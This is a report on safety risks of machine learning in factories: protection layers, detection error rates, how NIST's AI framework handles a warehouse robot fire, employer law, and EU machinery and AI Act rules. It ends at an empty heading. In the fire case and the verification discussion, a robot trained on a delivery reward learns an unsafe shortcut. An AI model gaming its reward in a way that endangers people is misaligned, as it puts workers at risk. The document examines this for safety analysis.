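# Safety risks of AI in manufacturing that general AI frameworks do not capture

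## How factories prevent accidents and where machine learning is used

Manufacturers use machine learning to adjust processes, inspect products, predict breakdowns, guide robots and advise staff. Machine learning models get their behaviour from data, whereas conventional programs follow rules that someone wrote down. An error by such a model in an office usually leads to a bad document or decision, but in a factory it can close a press on a worker's hand, overfill a vessel or allow a cracked brake part to be shipped. General AI frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out principles or management steps for AI in any sector. They include safety and reliability as goals, but they do not describe how a wrong prediction in a particular plant leads to an injury. That depends on the plant's equipment and the protections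 around it, which are often much older than the AI.

### From the sensor to the business network

On a line that makes plastic housings for power tools, an injection moulding machine clamps two halves of a steel mould together, forces molten plastic into the cavity, lets it cool and opens again. A robot lifts out the housing and sets it on a conveyor, where a camera photographs it before packing. The computers and devices that monitor or control this equipment are the line's operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology that handles orders and payroll.

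Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. At level 0 of the moulding line, a sensor measures the pressure in the mould. At level 1, a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that controls the machine in real time, reads the sensor, runs its program and sets the hydraulic valves many times a second. At level 2, the operator's screen shows the reading and any alarms, and the operator can enter a new target pressure (a setpoint). Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the system that assigns jobs to machines and the historian, a database that keeps years of readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Data mostly travels up through the levels, and commands travel down.

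*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists typical AI uses at each level. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* describes the factory uses in more detail. On the moulding line, these uses would fall roughly as follows, though plants differ in where they run inspection and process adjustment.

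| Purdue level | On the moulding line | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors, camera | Supplies the data on which models train |
| 1: local controllers | PLC, robot controller | Small models that spot anomalies; vision that guides the robot's grip |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screen, alarms | Early signs of equipment trouble; camera inspection; tuning of injection pressure |
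| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, job management | Forecasts of when a pump will need repair; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, finance, engineering documents | Language models; analysis of exported plant data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. But the level alone is a poor guide to danger. For example, one model on a level 3 server may send new setpoints to the PLC, while another on the same server only adds a line to a maintenance planner's list.

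### Hazards and layers of protection

A hazard is a possible source of harm. The moulding machine has several, including molten plastic and oil under high pressure, but the most obvious is the mould itself. It often closes with a force of a hundred tonnes or more, and workers reach between the halves to free stuck parts. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. The harm from the closing mould is a crushed hand or worse, and the software cannot make it less severe. The likelihood depends on how often people reach in, how often the mould might close while they do, and whether they could pull away in time.

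Since the severity is fixed, designers reduce the likelihood of harm. They give the machine a safety function, which is one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. Here, the safety function is an interlock that keeps the mould from closing while the guard door is open. A switch on the door cuts the supply to the clamp's valve, whatever the PLC's normal program commands. A mistake in that program can therefore spoil a batch of housings but should not cause the mould to crush anyone. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly, and CISA's guidance uses "safety" only in this sense.

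An interlock can fail, so many machines have further layers of protection. An older hydraulic moulding machine may have a steel bar that drops into place when the door opens and physically blocks the mould. These layers need to be independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten times a year a worker opens the door just as the PLC is commanding the mould to close. The interlock fails on one such occasion in 1,000 and the bar on one in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail on one occasion in 100,000, and the mould closes with the door open about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that both layers take their signal from the same door switch, and that a stuck switch is what makes the interlock fail. The bar then fails whenever the interlock does, and the mould closes with the door open about once in 100 years, even though neither device has been made worse.

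A learned model can raise the risk without changing any protective device. If a model tunes the injection pressure to save material, and the new settings make housings stick in the mould ten times as often, workers will open the door ten times as often too. The interlock and the bar work as before, but by the same arithmetic, the expected interval between accidents falls from 10,000 years to 1,000. Reviewers who checked only whether the model could override the interlock would miss this.

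### Training data, errors and missing specifications

To build the camera inspection, engineers collect thousands of photographs of housings that inspectors have labelled as sound or cracked. A training program uses these labelled photographs, called training data, to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The finished model gives each new photograph a score, and the line rejects the housing if the score exceeds a threshold the engineers have chosen.

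The model can pass a cracked housing, which is a missed detection (a false negative), or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Recall is the share of real defects that it detects. Suppose the line makes 10,000 housings a day, of which 100 have cracks. A model that catches 95 of them has a recall of 95%, and the other five are shipped. If it also rejects 2% of the 9,900 sound housings, it produces 198 false alarms, and about two thirds of the rejected housings are sound. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the five missed housings but throw away more sound ones, so production managers always have a reason to raise it.

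Overall accuracy does not show most of this. The model above is right for about 98% of housings, but a model that passed every housing would be right for 99% and have a recall of zero. In safety work the rare case is usually the one that matters, so recall and the conditions under which it was measured are far more informative than accuracy.

Engineers can write down the interlock's required behaviour in one line: if the door is open, the clamp valve has no supply. They can then list every combination of inputs and check each one. No one can do this for "cracked housing", because there are too many possible photographs to list and no inspector could fully put the concept into words. Labelled examples take the place of a specification, but they have gaps, such as a new colour of plastic, an ageing lamp, or a crack at an angle that no training photograph showed. Drawing on the research literature,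 the OECD lists changing light and subtle defects among the difficulties of visual inspection, and a shortage of recorded failures among those of predictive maintenance. A well-run plant has few breakdowns from which a model could learn.

Testing helps, but it only estimates the model's error rate. If the model finds every crack in a test set of 300 cracked housings, its true rate of missed detections could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to housings and lighting like those in the test. Accuracy may also fall later as the plant changes, a loss engineers call drift.

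### Advising, acting within limits and performing a safety function

The effect a wrong output can have depends on what is between the model and the machine. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collects cases from British industry for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its examples cover three degrees of authority for the model.

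**The model is used for advice.** Software analyses sensor data and maintenance records and recommends when to service a machine, and a person decides whether to follow the recommendation. A wrong recommendation does harm only if someone follows it, but a missing warning can also do harm. If the model gives no warning about a failing hydraulic pump, the planner may have no other reason to check it.

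**The model acts within limits.** Software changes settings without human approval, and ordinary control logic keeps them within a range that engineers have fixed. On the moulding line, a model might choose any injection pressure between two values stored in the PLC. Safety then depends on those values being right and on every combination of permitted settings being safe, which is harder to establish than the safety of each setting alone. Chambers and colleagues list process-plant models that "dynamically" set fill-level limits and monitor for overpressure. This is a borderline case because the model changes the limit itself. The vessel needs another high-level cut-off that the model cannot change, so that it stays safe when the model errs.

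**The model performs a safety function.** One case in the British collection is a system on refuse lorries that blocks the bin lift when a worker is in the danger zone. The OECD describes a similar factory system that detects people near heavy machinery and disables the machine. If either system fails to detect someone, that person is exposed to the hazard unless an independent safeguard is still in place.

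The same camera and model could be used at any of these degrees. A person-detector that counts near misses for a monthly safety meeting has an advisory role. If the plant connects its output to the machine's stop circuit and removes the fence, the detector performs a safety function. Its recall is the same in both roles, but in the second a missed detection can lead to an injury.

### What is known about adoption

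Chambers and colleagues asked HSE staff for examples and ran an anonymous industry survey from August to November 2024, mainly through LinkedIn. The survey had seven questions that invited free-text answers. After discarding 47 entries, including duplicates, wish lists and complaints about AI, they had 247 use cases from 14 sectors, 150 of them from the survey.

The researchers then used a language-processing model to sort the descriptions into categories, and it sorted 84% of a sample of 100 correctly. Health and safety management, much of which involved drafting risk assessments and similar documents, made up 25.9% of the cases. Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0%, monitoring of workers and workplaces 16.2%, and maintenance 3.6%. The remaining 82 cases, about a third, fitted none of these categories.

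Manufacturing was one of the three sectors with the most cases, along with construction and logistics and transport. The paper shows sector counts only in charts, but its text describes manufacturing's cases as mostly control of plant and equipment. This is the kind of use in which an error can most directly affect machinery.

The study is weak evidence of how common each use is, because its sample, as it acknowledges, is not statistically representative. People chose whether to respond, described their own systems and varied widely in what they knew. In 23.5% of the computer-vision cases, the respondent did not know what type of AI was involved, which suggests that some firms buy camera systems without learning what kind of AI they use. The wording of the survey probably shaped the results too. It offered hazard detection, risk prediction, safety training and health monitoring as sample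 answers, which may be why document drafting appears so often and why predictive maintenance, which the OECD describes as a mature factory use, barely appears. The study is better read as a catalogue of the uses companies report, including models with authority to stop equipment.

Official statistics, by contrast, come from large surveys but contain little detail about what the AI does. The OECD, using data from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, reports that 10.6% of EU manufacturers with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, up from 7% in 2021. The most common use was text mining, at 4.6%. Only 2.8% of manufacturers used AI to optimise production processes, which includes predictive maintenance and quality control. Image recognition was at 2.7%, and autonomous robots and similar machines were at 1.5%.

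Those averages are less reassuring than they look because AI for production processes is most common in petroleum processing, where 10.7% of firms used it, compared with 7.6% in pharmaceuticals. Refineries handle large quantities of flammable material, so a process accident there can be among the worst. Most of the technology also comes from outside the firm, and fewer than 2% of EU manufacturers had developed AI in-house.

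The 2024 figures are already dated. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of all EU businesses used AI in 2025, while the OECD's figure for 2024 was 13%. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Finnish enterprises using AI, across all sectors, rose 17 percentage points in one year. Manufacturing has trailed the EU average, but its use of AI has probably grown too.

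In early May 2026, 19.8% of U.S. businesses were using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, so a count of firms understates how many people work alongside the technology. Manufacturing ranks in the lower half of sectors for AI use in the same survey, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. North Carolina businesses used AI less in production than in sales and marketing.

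The trade article *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) reports that 87% of US manufacturing facilities still do not use AI, so about 13% do. The figure comes from a software vendor, Digit Software, which used data from the Census survey. The fourfold rise in the headline deserves caution because the U.S. Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any business function". A plant whose only AI is a chatbot in the sales office may now count as a user.

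None of these figures separates models that advise from models that act. The EU survey comes closest, with its 1.5% figure for autonomous robots and similar machines. But its category for workflow software, which 3.2% of manufacturers reported using, combines automation with decision support.

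## What general AI frameworks and safety law require

A manufacturer that installs a learned model can follow general AI frameworks, which are mostly voluntary, and must obey safety law, which covers machines, workplaces and products. The frameworks don't address the plant, and most safety law doesn't mention AI. Whether this leaves a gap depends on what each requires the manufacturer to do.

### What the frameworks ask for

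NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policy and assigns responsibility. Under "map", it describes the system, its setting and the harm it could do. Under "measure", it tests the system, and under "manage", it decides what to do about the risks and monitors them after installation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks the functions into 72 numbered clauses, each of which states an outcome without prescribing a method.

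The main safety clause, Measure 2.6, says the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system fails safely when operating beyond its knowledge limits. Risks of death or serious injury get the most urgent attention. NIST's commentary on the clause, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6*, lists manufacturing among the settings where a failure can cause physical harm. NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions, and firms can adopt as many or as few as they like. The suggestions in its *Manage* chapter include prioritising physical safety and monitoring for drift.

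NIST's AI framework does not set a tolerable level of risk. NIST tells organisations to follow their sector's rules where these exist, and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance. The framework therefore gives a plant manager no figure for how often a mould may close on someone, such as once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000.

NIST's advice on which AI systems to prioritize could mislead a factory. NIST suggests that a system may need less attention at first if it interacts only with other computers and trains on non-sensitive data, such as measurements from the physical environment. A model that reads pressure sensors and sends setpoints to a PLC fits that description. NIST adds that such systems can still have "downstream safety or social implications", but the default ranking reflects a concern with personal data and can give a dangerous model in a plant the lowest priority.

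ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a firm's management system for AI, including policies, roles, risk assessments, an assessment of each system's effects on people, internal audits and corrective action. An outside auditor can certify that a firm meets the standard, which is not possible with NIST's framework. But the auditor certifies how the firm manages AI, and the firm sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a certificate is not evidence that a particular model is safe next to a particular press.

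The European Commission's expert group on AI finalised its assessment list for trustworthy AI in 2020. The list is a voluntary questionnaire built around seven requirements, one of which is technical robustness and safety. Of the three documents, it is the closest to how a safety engineer thinks. Its questions cover whether the organisation has defined how critical the consequences of a fault would be, whether a duplicate or conventional system could take over, and how the organisation will know that a change calls for a new safety review. But the questions are the same for a bank and a foundry, and they do not mention guards, interlocks or energy sources.

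### The complaint from manufacturing research

Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, researchers at Cambridge and three other British universities, write in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) that practitioners often find general AI frameworks "too general and abstract for any useful insight". They also warn about how factories staff AI projects. Either manufacturing engineers teach themselves machine learning as the need arises, or an AI team that knows little about manufacturing is brought in. This can lead to risky practices, with decisions that are hard to trace and explain.

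Their evidence for the complaint is thin. They did not survey manufacturers, and they cite two earlier publications for the sentence about practitioners. The studies they describe in more detail concern related problems. One found that developers wanted more practical guidance from software for checking fairness, and another found that firms lacked tools to protect their models from attack. The complaint is plausible, but it still needs to be tested by observing staff at a plant as they try to use a framework.

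The paper replaces the list of principles with the steps of building a model, so that an engineer can see at which step each problem arises. It adapts an existing account of the machine-learning lifecycle and adds short cases to each step, 22 in all.

**Collecting and preparing data.** A train manufacturer wants to predict engine wear from metal particles in the oil. The particle count should rise as the engine wears, but on one train it sometimes falls. An analyst rides along and finds that the engine leaks and the crew keeps topping it up with fresh oil, so the data do not show how worn the engine is. In another case, operators must enter the cause of each stoppage at their workstation. They almost never choose "operator error" and usually choose "random stoppage" because it is quickest to select.

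**Choosing and training the model.** A machine-tool producer without data scientists uses an automated tool to predict its energy consumption. The tool reports more than 95% accuracy, but months later the accountants notice that it has vastly underestimated the bills. The model was fitted too closely to old data, which included too few changes in the production schedule.

The **verification** step checks that a model works under the conditions where it will be used. Brintrup and colleagues stress that simulations leave things out. They describe a warehouse robot that is rewarded for each item it delivers. If it trained without moving obstacles, it may learn shortcuts that are unsafe when people walk through the building.

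**Deployment.** A model estimates how long a forging machine will run before its next failure. The estimates are good until the plant changes its supplier of raw material. The new metal has a slightly different specification and puts higher loads on the machine, and the model becomes less accurate.

These cases illustrate how a failure could happen. They are not measured incidents, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur. The paper says they come from current practice, but it names no plants, gives no dates or injury records, and calls the work a "thought exercise" in its conclusion.

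Many of them also have little to do with physical safety. In nine of the 22, the stated risk includes unfair outcomes or a breach of privacy. Examples are a voice-control system that cannot understand regional accents, a supplier rating that favours newer firms, and a distancing monitor that managers use against union organisers. Only four mention unsafe operation, and only one describes a physical accident. The 38 research questions also give little attention to physical safety. Eight follow from the discussion of surveillance, data use and regulation, three concern the verification of models in noisy plants, and none covers guards, interlocks or any other protective equipment. The paper set out to make general principles specific to manufacturing, but it leaves out most of what keeps factory workers safe.

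### The cleaning-robot fire, clause by clause

The one accident is a good test of the complaint. A company wants robots to clean its warehouse after the shift ends, and it buys the machine learning as a service from a well-known provider. To save time, the provider uses transfer learning, the reuse of what a model has learned elsewhere. It takes the reward function, the score used in training to define success, from similar cleaning robots and adapts it to the new building. The provider observes the warehouse for a while, and the pilot goes well. Then the cleaning materials change. A robot takes a shortcut through an area where a chemical process is under way, which nobody had programmed it to avoid, and a fire starts.

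Brintrup and colleagues attribute the fire to insufficient verification. They do not say what ignited or how the new cleaning material contributed. Their suggested remedies include more test cases and a "safety cage" that hands control to a predictable program when the model's output is uncertain. They also suggest transfer learning, although it helped cause the problem.

Suppose the company had worked through NIST's clauses from the start.

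At the time of purchase, Govern 6.1 and Map 4.1 call for a way to find risks in third-party technology, and Manage 3.2 calls for monitoring pre-trained models. A conscientious team would have asked the provider where else the reward function had worked and how those buildings differed from this one. Asking would have been useful, but the company in the case seems to have relied on the provider's reputation instead.

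During planning, Map 1.1 has the team document the setting and its assumptions, Map 2.2 the limits of the system's knowledge, and Map 5.1 the likelihood and size of each impact it has identified. The chemical process might well have come up at this stage if someone present knew about it. But the clauses give no method for finding impacts, such as walking the robot's routes with a list of every substance and energy source along them.

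Measure 2.3 requires a demonstration before launch under conditions similar to those of real use. The pilot would have passed because the warehouse was still using the old cleaning material. Measure 2.5 requires the team to document where the results may no longer hold. Measure 2.6 requires the robot to fail safely beyond its knowledge limits, but a robot that detects a clear floor and a short route, as this one did, may take an unsafe shortcut without exceeding any limit it can detect.

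After launch, Manage 2.4 requires someone to have the means and the responsibility to switch the robots off. Manage 4.1 requires a monitoring plan that includes "change management", and this clause comes closest to preventing the fire. But it covers changes in the management of the AI system, and the fire involved a change in the contents of a drum. The robot, its software and its map of the building stayed the same. The person who orders cleaning supplies would have had no reason to consult the robot's monitoring plan.

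The company could therefore have completed every clause in good faith without asking whether anything the robot carries, spills or gives off could start a fire or a reaction anywhere it can go. A process-safety engineer would routinely ask this, and would ask it again when the cleaning material changed. The engineer would also ask what keeps the robot out of the chemical area if its software is wrong. Locking the door to that area would have prevented this fire, even with the same model.

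Measure 2.6 is arguably broad enough to cover all this, and a team that included a process-safety engineer would probably have identified it. But the decisive knowledge would have come from the engineer. The framework provides a place to record that knowledge but does not require it.

### Whether a manufacturing profile exists

NIST did not intend the framework to be used alone. The framework describes profiles, which adapt its clauses to a particular sector or use, such as hiring or fair housing. NIST also advises organisations to follow existing safety guidelines for their field. On this view, it is unfair to criticise the framework for being generic, and plant-specific questions belong in a manufacturing profile.

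The main web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note from April 2026, but no profile for manufacturing or OT. Without one, the reply is unconvincing. According to the page, NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, and it plans to update the playbook only afterwards. A manufacturer that builds its procedures on the current clause numbers may have to redo some of those procedures.

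*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) comes closest to what manufacturers need. It announces a profile for critical infrastructure that will cover OT and industrial control systems. The profile is meant to address predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and old equipment. Examples include robots with redundant safety systems and plant monitoring that detects when conditions leave the range in which the model has been verified. These are the right subjects, but the note is only two pages long and is mainly a request to industry for use cases and "points of pain". It contains no clauses that a plant could apply.

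Many manufacturers may fall outside the profile. Sheh and Stanley intend it for all critical infrastructure sectors, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives energy, water and transportation as examples. The US government's list of these sectors also includes chemicals and "critical manufacturing", which covers metals, machinery, and electrical and transport equipment. A refinery supplier might be covered, but a firm that moulds housings for power tools probably would not be. For now, the most specific official advice is the 2025 guidance on AI in OT, in which CISA and its partners warn of drift and of AI that bypasses safety processes.

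### Employers' duties

A stronger reply to the complaint is that factories are already among the most heavily regulated workplaces, and the law holds the employer responsible for a crushed hand whether a worn valve or a machine-learning model caused it. If so, AI frameworks don't need to mention presses and solvents, because other rules do.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees and others affected by the work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This means an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Regulations from 1999 require employers to carry out a suitable risk assessment and review it after any significant change. Regulations from 1998 require measures that keep people away from dangerous machine parts or stop those parts before anyone reaches them.

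In the EU, the 1989 framework directive on safety at work (89/391/EEC) makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect related to the work, and member states have written this into national law. Employers must assess the risks, including those from their choice of equipment and chemicals. They must also consult workers or their representatives when they plan to introduce new technology, and this duty applies to AI without amendment.

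The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to comply with specific standards, such as the one on machine guarding. Where no standard applies, the Act's "general duty clause" requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce the clause, the government must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed. Unlike British and EU law, US federal law has no general requirement for a written risk assessment of every workplace.

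The word "recognised" probably does not exclude most factory accidents involving AI, even though few people have yet recognised the ways in which learned models fail. The hazard on the moulding line is the closing mould, which the industry has recognised for generations, and the model only affects how often someone is exposed to it. The defence that a hazard was not recognised looks stronger where the model itself creates the dangerous condition, for example by steering a reaction into a range that no operator had tried.

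These duties apply when the model changes the injection pressure to save material and makes housings stick ten times as often. In Britain and the EU, the employer should have assessed the change, and workers who open the guard door all day could have told the assessor about the sticking. In the United States, the guarding standard would still apply. In all three places, an employer would find it hard to avoid blame by pointing to the software vendor.

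The statutes require the employer to assess the risk but give no method for doing so. They do not mention that the effect of a pressure model may appear at the guard door, or specify how many test images justify trust in a detector or what to ask a vendor who will not disclose the training data. This matters because, as the OECD figures showed, very few manufacturers develop AI in-house.

The law is most specific about sites where the largest accidents could happen. Sites that hold dangerous substances above certain quantities must analyse their processes in writing under the EU's Seveso rules, the British regulations on major accident hazards or the US standard on process safety management. A motorist whose car has a cracked brake part depends on product-safety and liability law, because the employer's duty to its employees does not cover motorists.

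Someone is legally responsible when factory AI injures a worker, but neither the general AI frameworks nor the employer's general duty sets out how a plant should trace a model's error to an injury.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The employer's duty begins when the machine arrives, but EU law also regulates the machine before it is sold. This part of safety law covers AI most extensively. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that tracks occupational risks in Europe, explains that the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its duties fall mainly on the machine's builder (the "manufacturer"), including a factory that builds a machine for its own use. Great Britain keeps its own rules, derived from the old directive. US federal safety law has no equivalent and regulates the employer.

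The builder must meet a list of essential health and safety requirements and carry out a risk assessment, which must cover any behaviour that the builder intends to evolve after the sale. Under the requirements, a system with such behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must record data on its safety-related decisions. If the system uses machine learning to perform a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it before sale. For most other machinery, the builder may carry out the assessment alone.

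The phrase "self-evolving" clearly covers a person-detector that keeps learning in the customer's plant, but it may not cover a model that stops learning before delivery. Builders train most industrial models once, on a fixed dataset, and then freeze them. A builder could argue that a frozen model no longer evolves and needs no independent assessment. Yet nobody can fully describe what a frozen model will do, which is the weakness that makes independent assessment worthwhile.

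A plant that buys a machine can also take on the builder's legal duties for what it changes, if the change is a "substantial modification". This means a change that the builder did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk so far that the machine needs new guards or protective devices. Adding a model can count even if only the software changes. But the pressure model might not count, because the existing interlock and bar still work, and a plant could reasonably conclude that the machine needs no new guard.

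### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the relevant product law requires an independent assessment. Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, almost none of the act applies, and the legislators rely on the product law to take up the act's requirements.

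Machinery was at the top of Section A until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B with effect from July 2026. The omnibus also requires the European Commission to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Commission adopts under powers the legislators have given it. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It must apply by 2 August 2028.

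This leaves a gap of about 18 months. A machine with a learned safety component that goes on sale in February 2027 must meet the Machinery Regulation, but the detailed AI requirements will not yet bind its builder. In the meantime, builders may use technical standards written for the AI Act, and compliance with them will count as compliance with the corresponding machinery requirements. Legislators gave the delay in preparing those standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

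Industry wanted the move. DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association of Europe's digital technology companies, has argued for leaving AI in regulated products to the laws of each sector. The argument is that the builder of a robot with a learned anti-collision system should not have to satisfy two regulations, two sets of standards and perhaps two authorities for one component. Machinery specialists also understand guards and stopping distances better than a general AI regulator does, and the cleaning-robot case supports the same criticism of general frameworks.

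For products in Section A, the European Union already includes the AI requirements in the assessment under the product law, and it lets firms combine the risk management and quality systems for both laws. Builders had to meet two sets of requirements, but they did not have to go through two full procedures. This weakens part of the case for the change, which EUROGIP presents as sparing builders a separate assessment under the AI Act. The change mostly saves them the work of reconciling two texts.

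The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents trade unions at EU level, has opposed the digital omnibus as deregulation. The legislators respond that the obligations have only moved, since the delegated act must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP is more cautious and notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The unions have a further argument that does not depend on the Commission's draft. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them and monitor how they work. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. Article 26 no longer applies to machinery, and the delegated act does not have to reflect it. It would not fit easily there, because the delegated act adds requirements for the design of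 products and not for the conduct of employers. Employers still have an older duty to consult workers about new technology, and a diligent employer would take much the same steps under it. But the specific obligation tied to high-risk AI has gone, and the employer's general duty has to take its place.

### Which uses fall to the general duty

The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation excludes systems that firms use solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, quality control and similar tasks, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

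These provisions are hard to apply to the pressure model. Its seller describes it as performance optimisation, and under the regulation's preamble the provider determines a system's purpose. The model's errors make workers open the guard door more often, which in the earlier example made an accident ten times as likely, but they do not close the mould on anyone. The seller would argue that the model's failure endangers nobody because the interlock still protects the worker, while an injured worker's lawyer would argue that a tenfold increase in risk counts as endangering them. The dispute may not affect whether the model is classed as high-risk, because the product law must also require an independent assessment, and the Machinery Regulation requires one for learned systems only if they perform a safety function.

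The table sets out where common factory uses fall in the EU. It assumes that each system does only what the first column describes.

| Use of AI | Machinery law | Other rules that carry the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector that stops a robot when a person approaches | Applies in full, with independent assessment if the system counts as self-evolving; AI requirements due by August 2028 | Employer's duty to install and use it properly |
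| Model built into a new machine that adjusts settings within limits | Covers the machine and its builder's risk assessment; the model is not normally high-risk | Employer's duty once the settings affect how people work |
| The same model, added by the plant to an old machine | Applies only if the change is a substantial modification | Employer's duty |
| Camera that rejects cracked parts | Does not treat the camera as a safety component if it serves only quality control | Product-safety and liability law |
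| Software that forecasts breakdowns | Usually does not apply to software on a separate server | Employer's duty to maintain equipment |
| Language model that advises operators | Usually does not apply | Employer's duty to train and supervise |
| System that monitors and rates workers | Does not apply | AI Act directly, as high-risk, from December 2027 |
| Learned safety device on a pressure vessel | Separate law on pressure equipment | AI Act directly, if high-risk, from August 2028 |

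The last row presents a complication for chemical plants because the omnibus moved only machinery out of Section A. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain there, so the Machinery Regulation may cover one learned safety device in a plant while the AI Act itself covers another.

The row on worker monitoring shows that general AI regulation has different priorities from a plant. From December 2027, the AI Act will require risk management, logs and human oversight for a system that scores the performance of press operators, but usually not for a model that changes how often those operators reach into the press. For that model, the Act mainly requires the company to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The omnibus has softened this duty too, so nobody is required to have a particular level of knowledge.

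Machinery law therefore applies most fully where a learned model performs a safety function. In the British survey by Chambers and colleagues, manufacturers mostly reported AI that controls plant and equipment. Much of that AI will count as optimisation or automation rather than as a safety function. For those models, the employer's risk assessment is often the only place where the law requires anyone to consider how the model's output could injure someone.

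## Learned models that control production processes

A learned model that helps control a process can estimate a quantity that no instrument measures, choose setpoints for the existing controllers, or operate valves and fans directly after learning by trial and error. An error in any of these tasks can bring the process closer to an accident.

In an example reactor, a liquid feed reacts in a stirred tank and gives off heat. Cooling water removes the heat, and a conventional controller adjusts the water valve to hold the temperature at its setpoint. If the temperature reaches 180°C, a separate protective system, called the trip, stops the feed and fully opens the cooling valve.

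### Estimating what no instrument measures

The amount of unreacted feed in a reaction tank determines how much heat the reaction could still release. Measuring it may require taking a sample and waiting an hour for the laboratory result. Engineers can instead train a model, often called a soft sensor, on past laboratory results and the temperature, flow and pressure readings taken at the same times. The model then estimates the concentration from current readings every few seconds, and an operator or a controller uses the estimate to set the feed rate.

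The soft sensor's estimate is accurate only if its input readings are accurate. If the flow meter sticks at its last value, the soft sensor continues to produce plausible concentrations, so operators are less likely to notice the fault than if the meter read zero. The next laboratory result would reveal the error, but it arrives an hour late.

Unfamiliar operating states are a harder problem. Most laboratory samples come from normal running, when a cool reactor usually means that little feed is going in. If the catalyst weakens and the reaction stalls, the temperature falls while unreacted feed accumulates. The model may then estimate a low concentration, because low temperatures and low concentrations went together in its training data. If the reaction restarts, all the accumulated feed can react at once. Some plant states are rare, and others have never occurred. The chemicals company Evonik,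 which uses learned models in its own plants, acknowledges that historical data cover only a fraction of possible states.

Adding instruments helps but does not always solve the problem. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Each storage tank has three temperature sensors, more than most industrial sites would install. The engineers still cannot accurately determine how much heat a tank holds, because the water settles into layers of different temperatures.

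### Choosing setpoints

A setpoint optimiser takes in current readings and sometimes prices or forecasts. It predicts the cost and product quality for many possible settings and picks the cheapest combination that stays within its limits. It then sends those settings to an operator as advice or directly to the controllers.

In November 2026, Evonik described an advisory system in use at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. A full physical simulation of the plant is too slow to guide live decisions, so engineers simulated more than a million operating states in advance and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The system reads live data and shows its recommendations on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow them. Evonik reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications but does not say how it made the comparison.

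Evonik says that such plants often run with safety margins to ensure product quality, and that these margins use extra energy. The optimiser saves energy by finding where the plant can run with smaller ones. These margins protect the product, but margins that protect people also use energy or reduce output. Nothing in the optimisation preserves the distance from the trip unless engineers assign that distance a value or fix a limit well short of the trip.

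Optimisation also magnifies a model's errors. If the model compares thousands of settings and slightly underestimates the cost or temperature of some, those settings are more likely to be chosen. The chosen setting is therefore likely to be worse than predicted, even if the model is right on average. Few plants will have run at that setting before, so there may be no data to correct the prediction.

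### What a higher setpoint does to the trip

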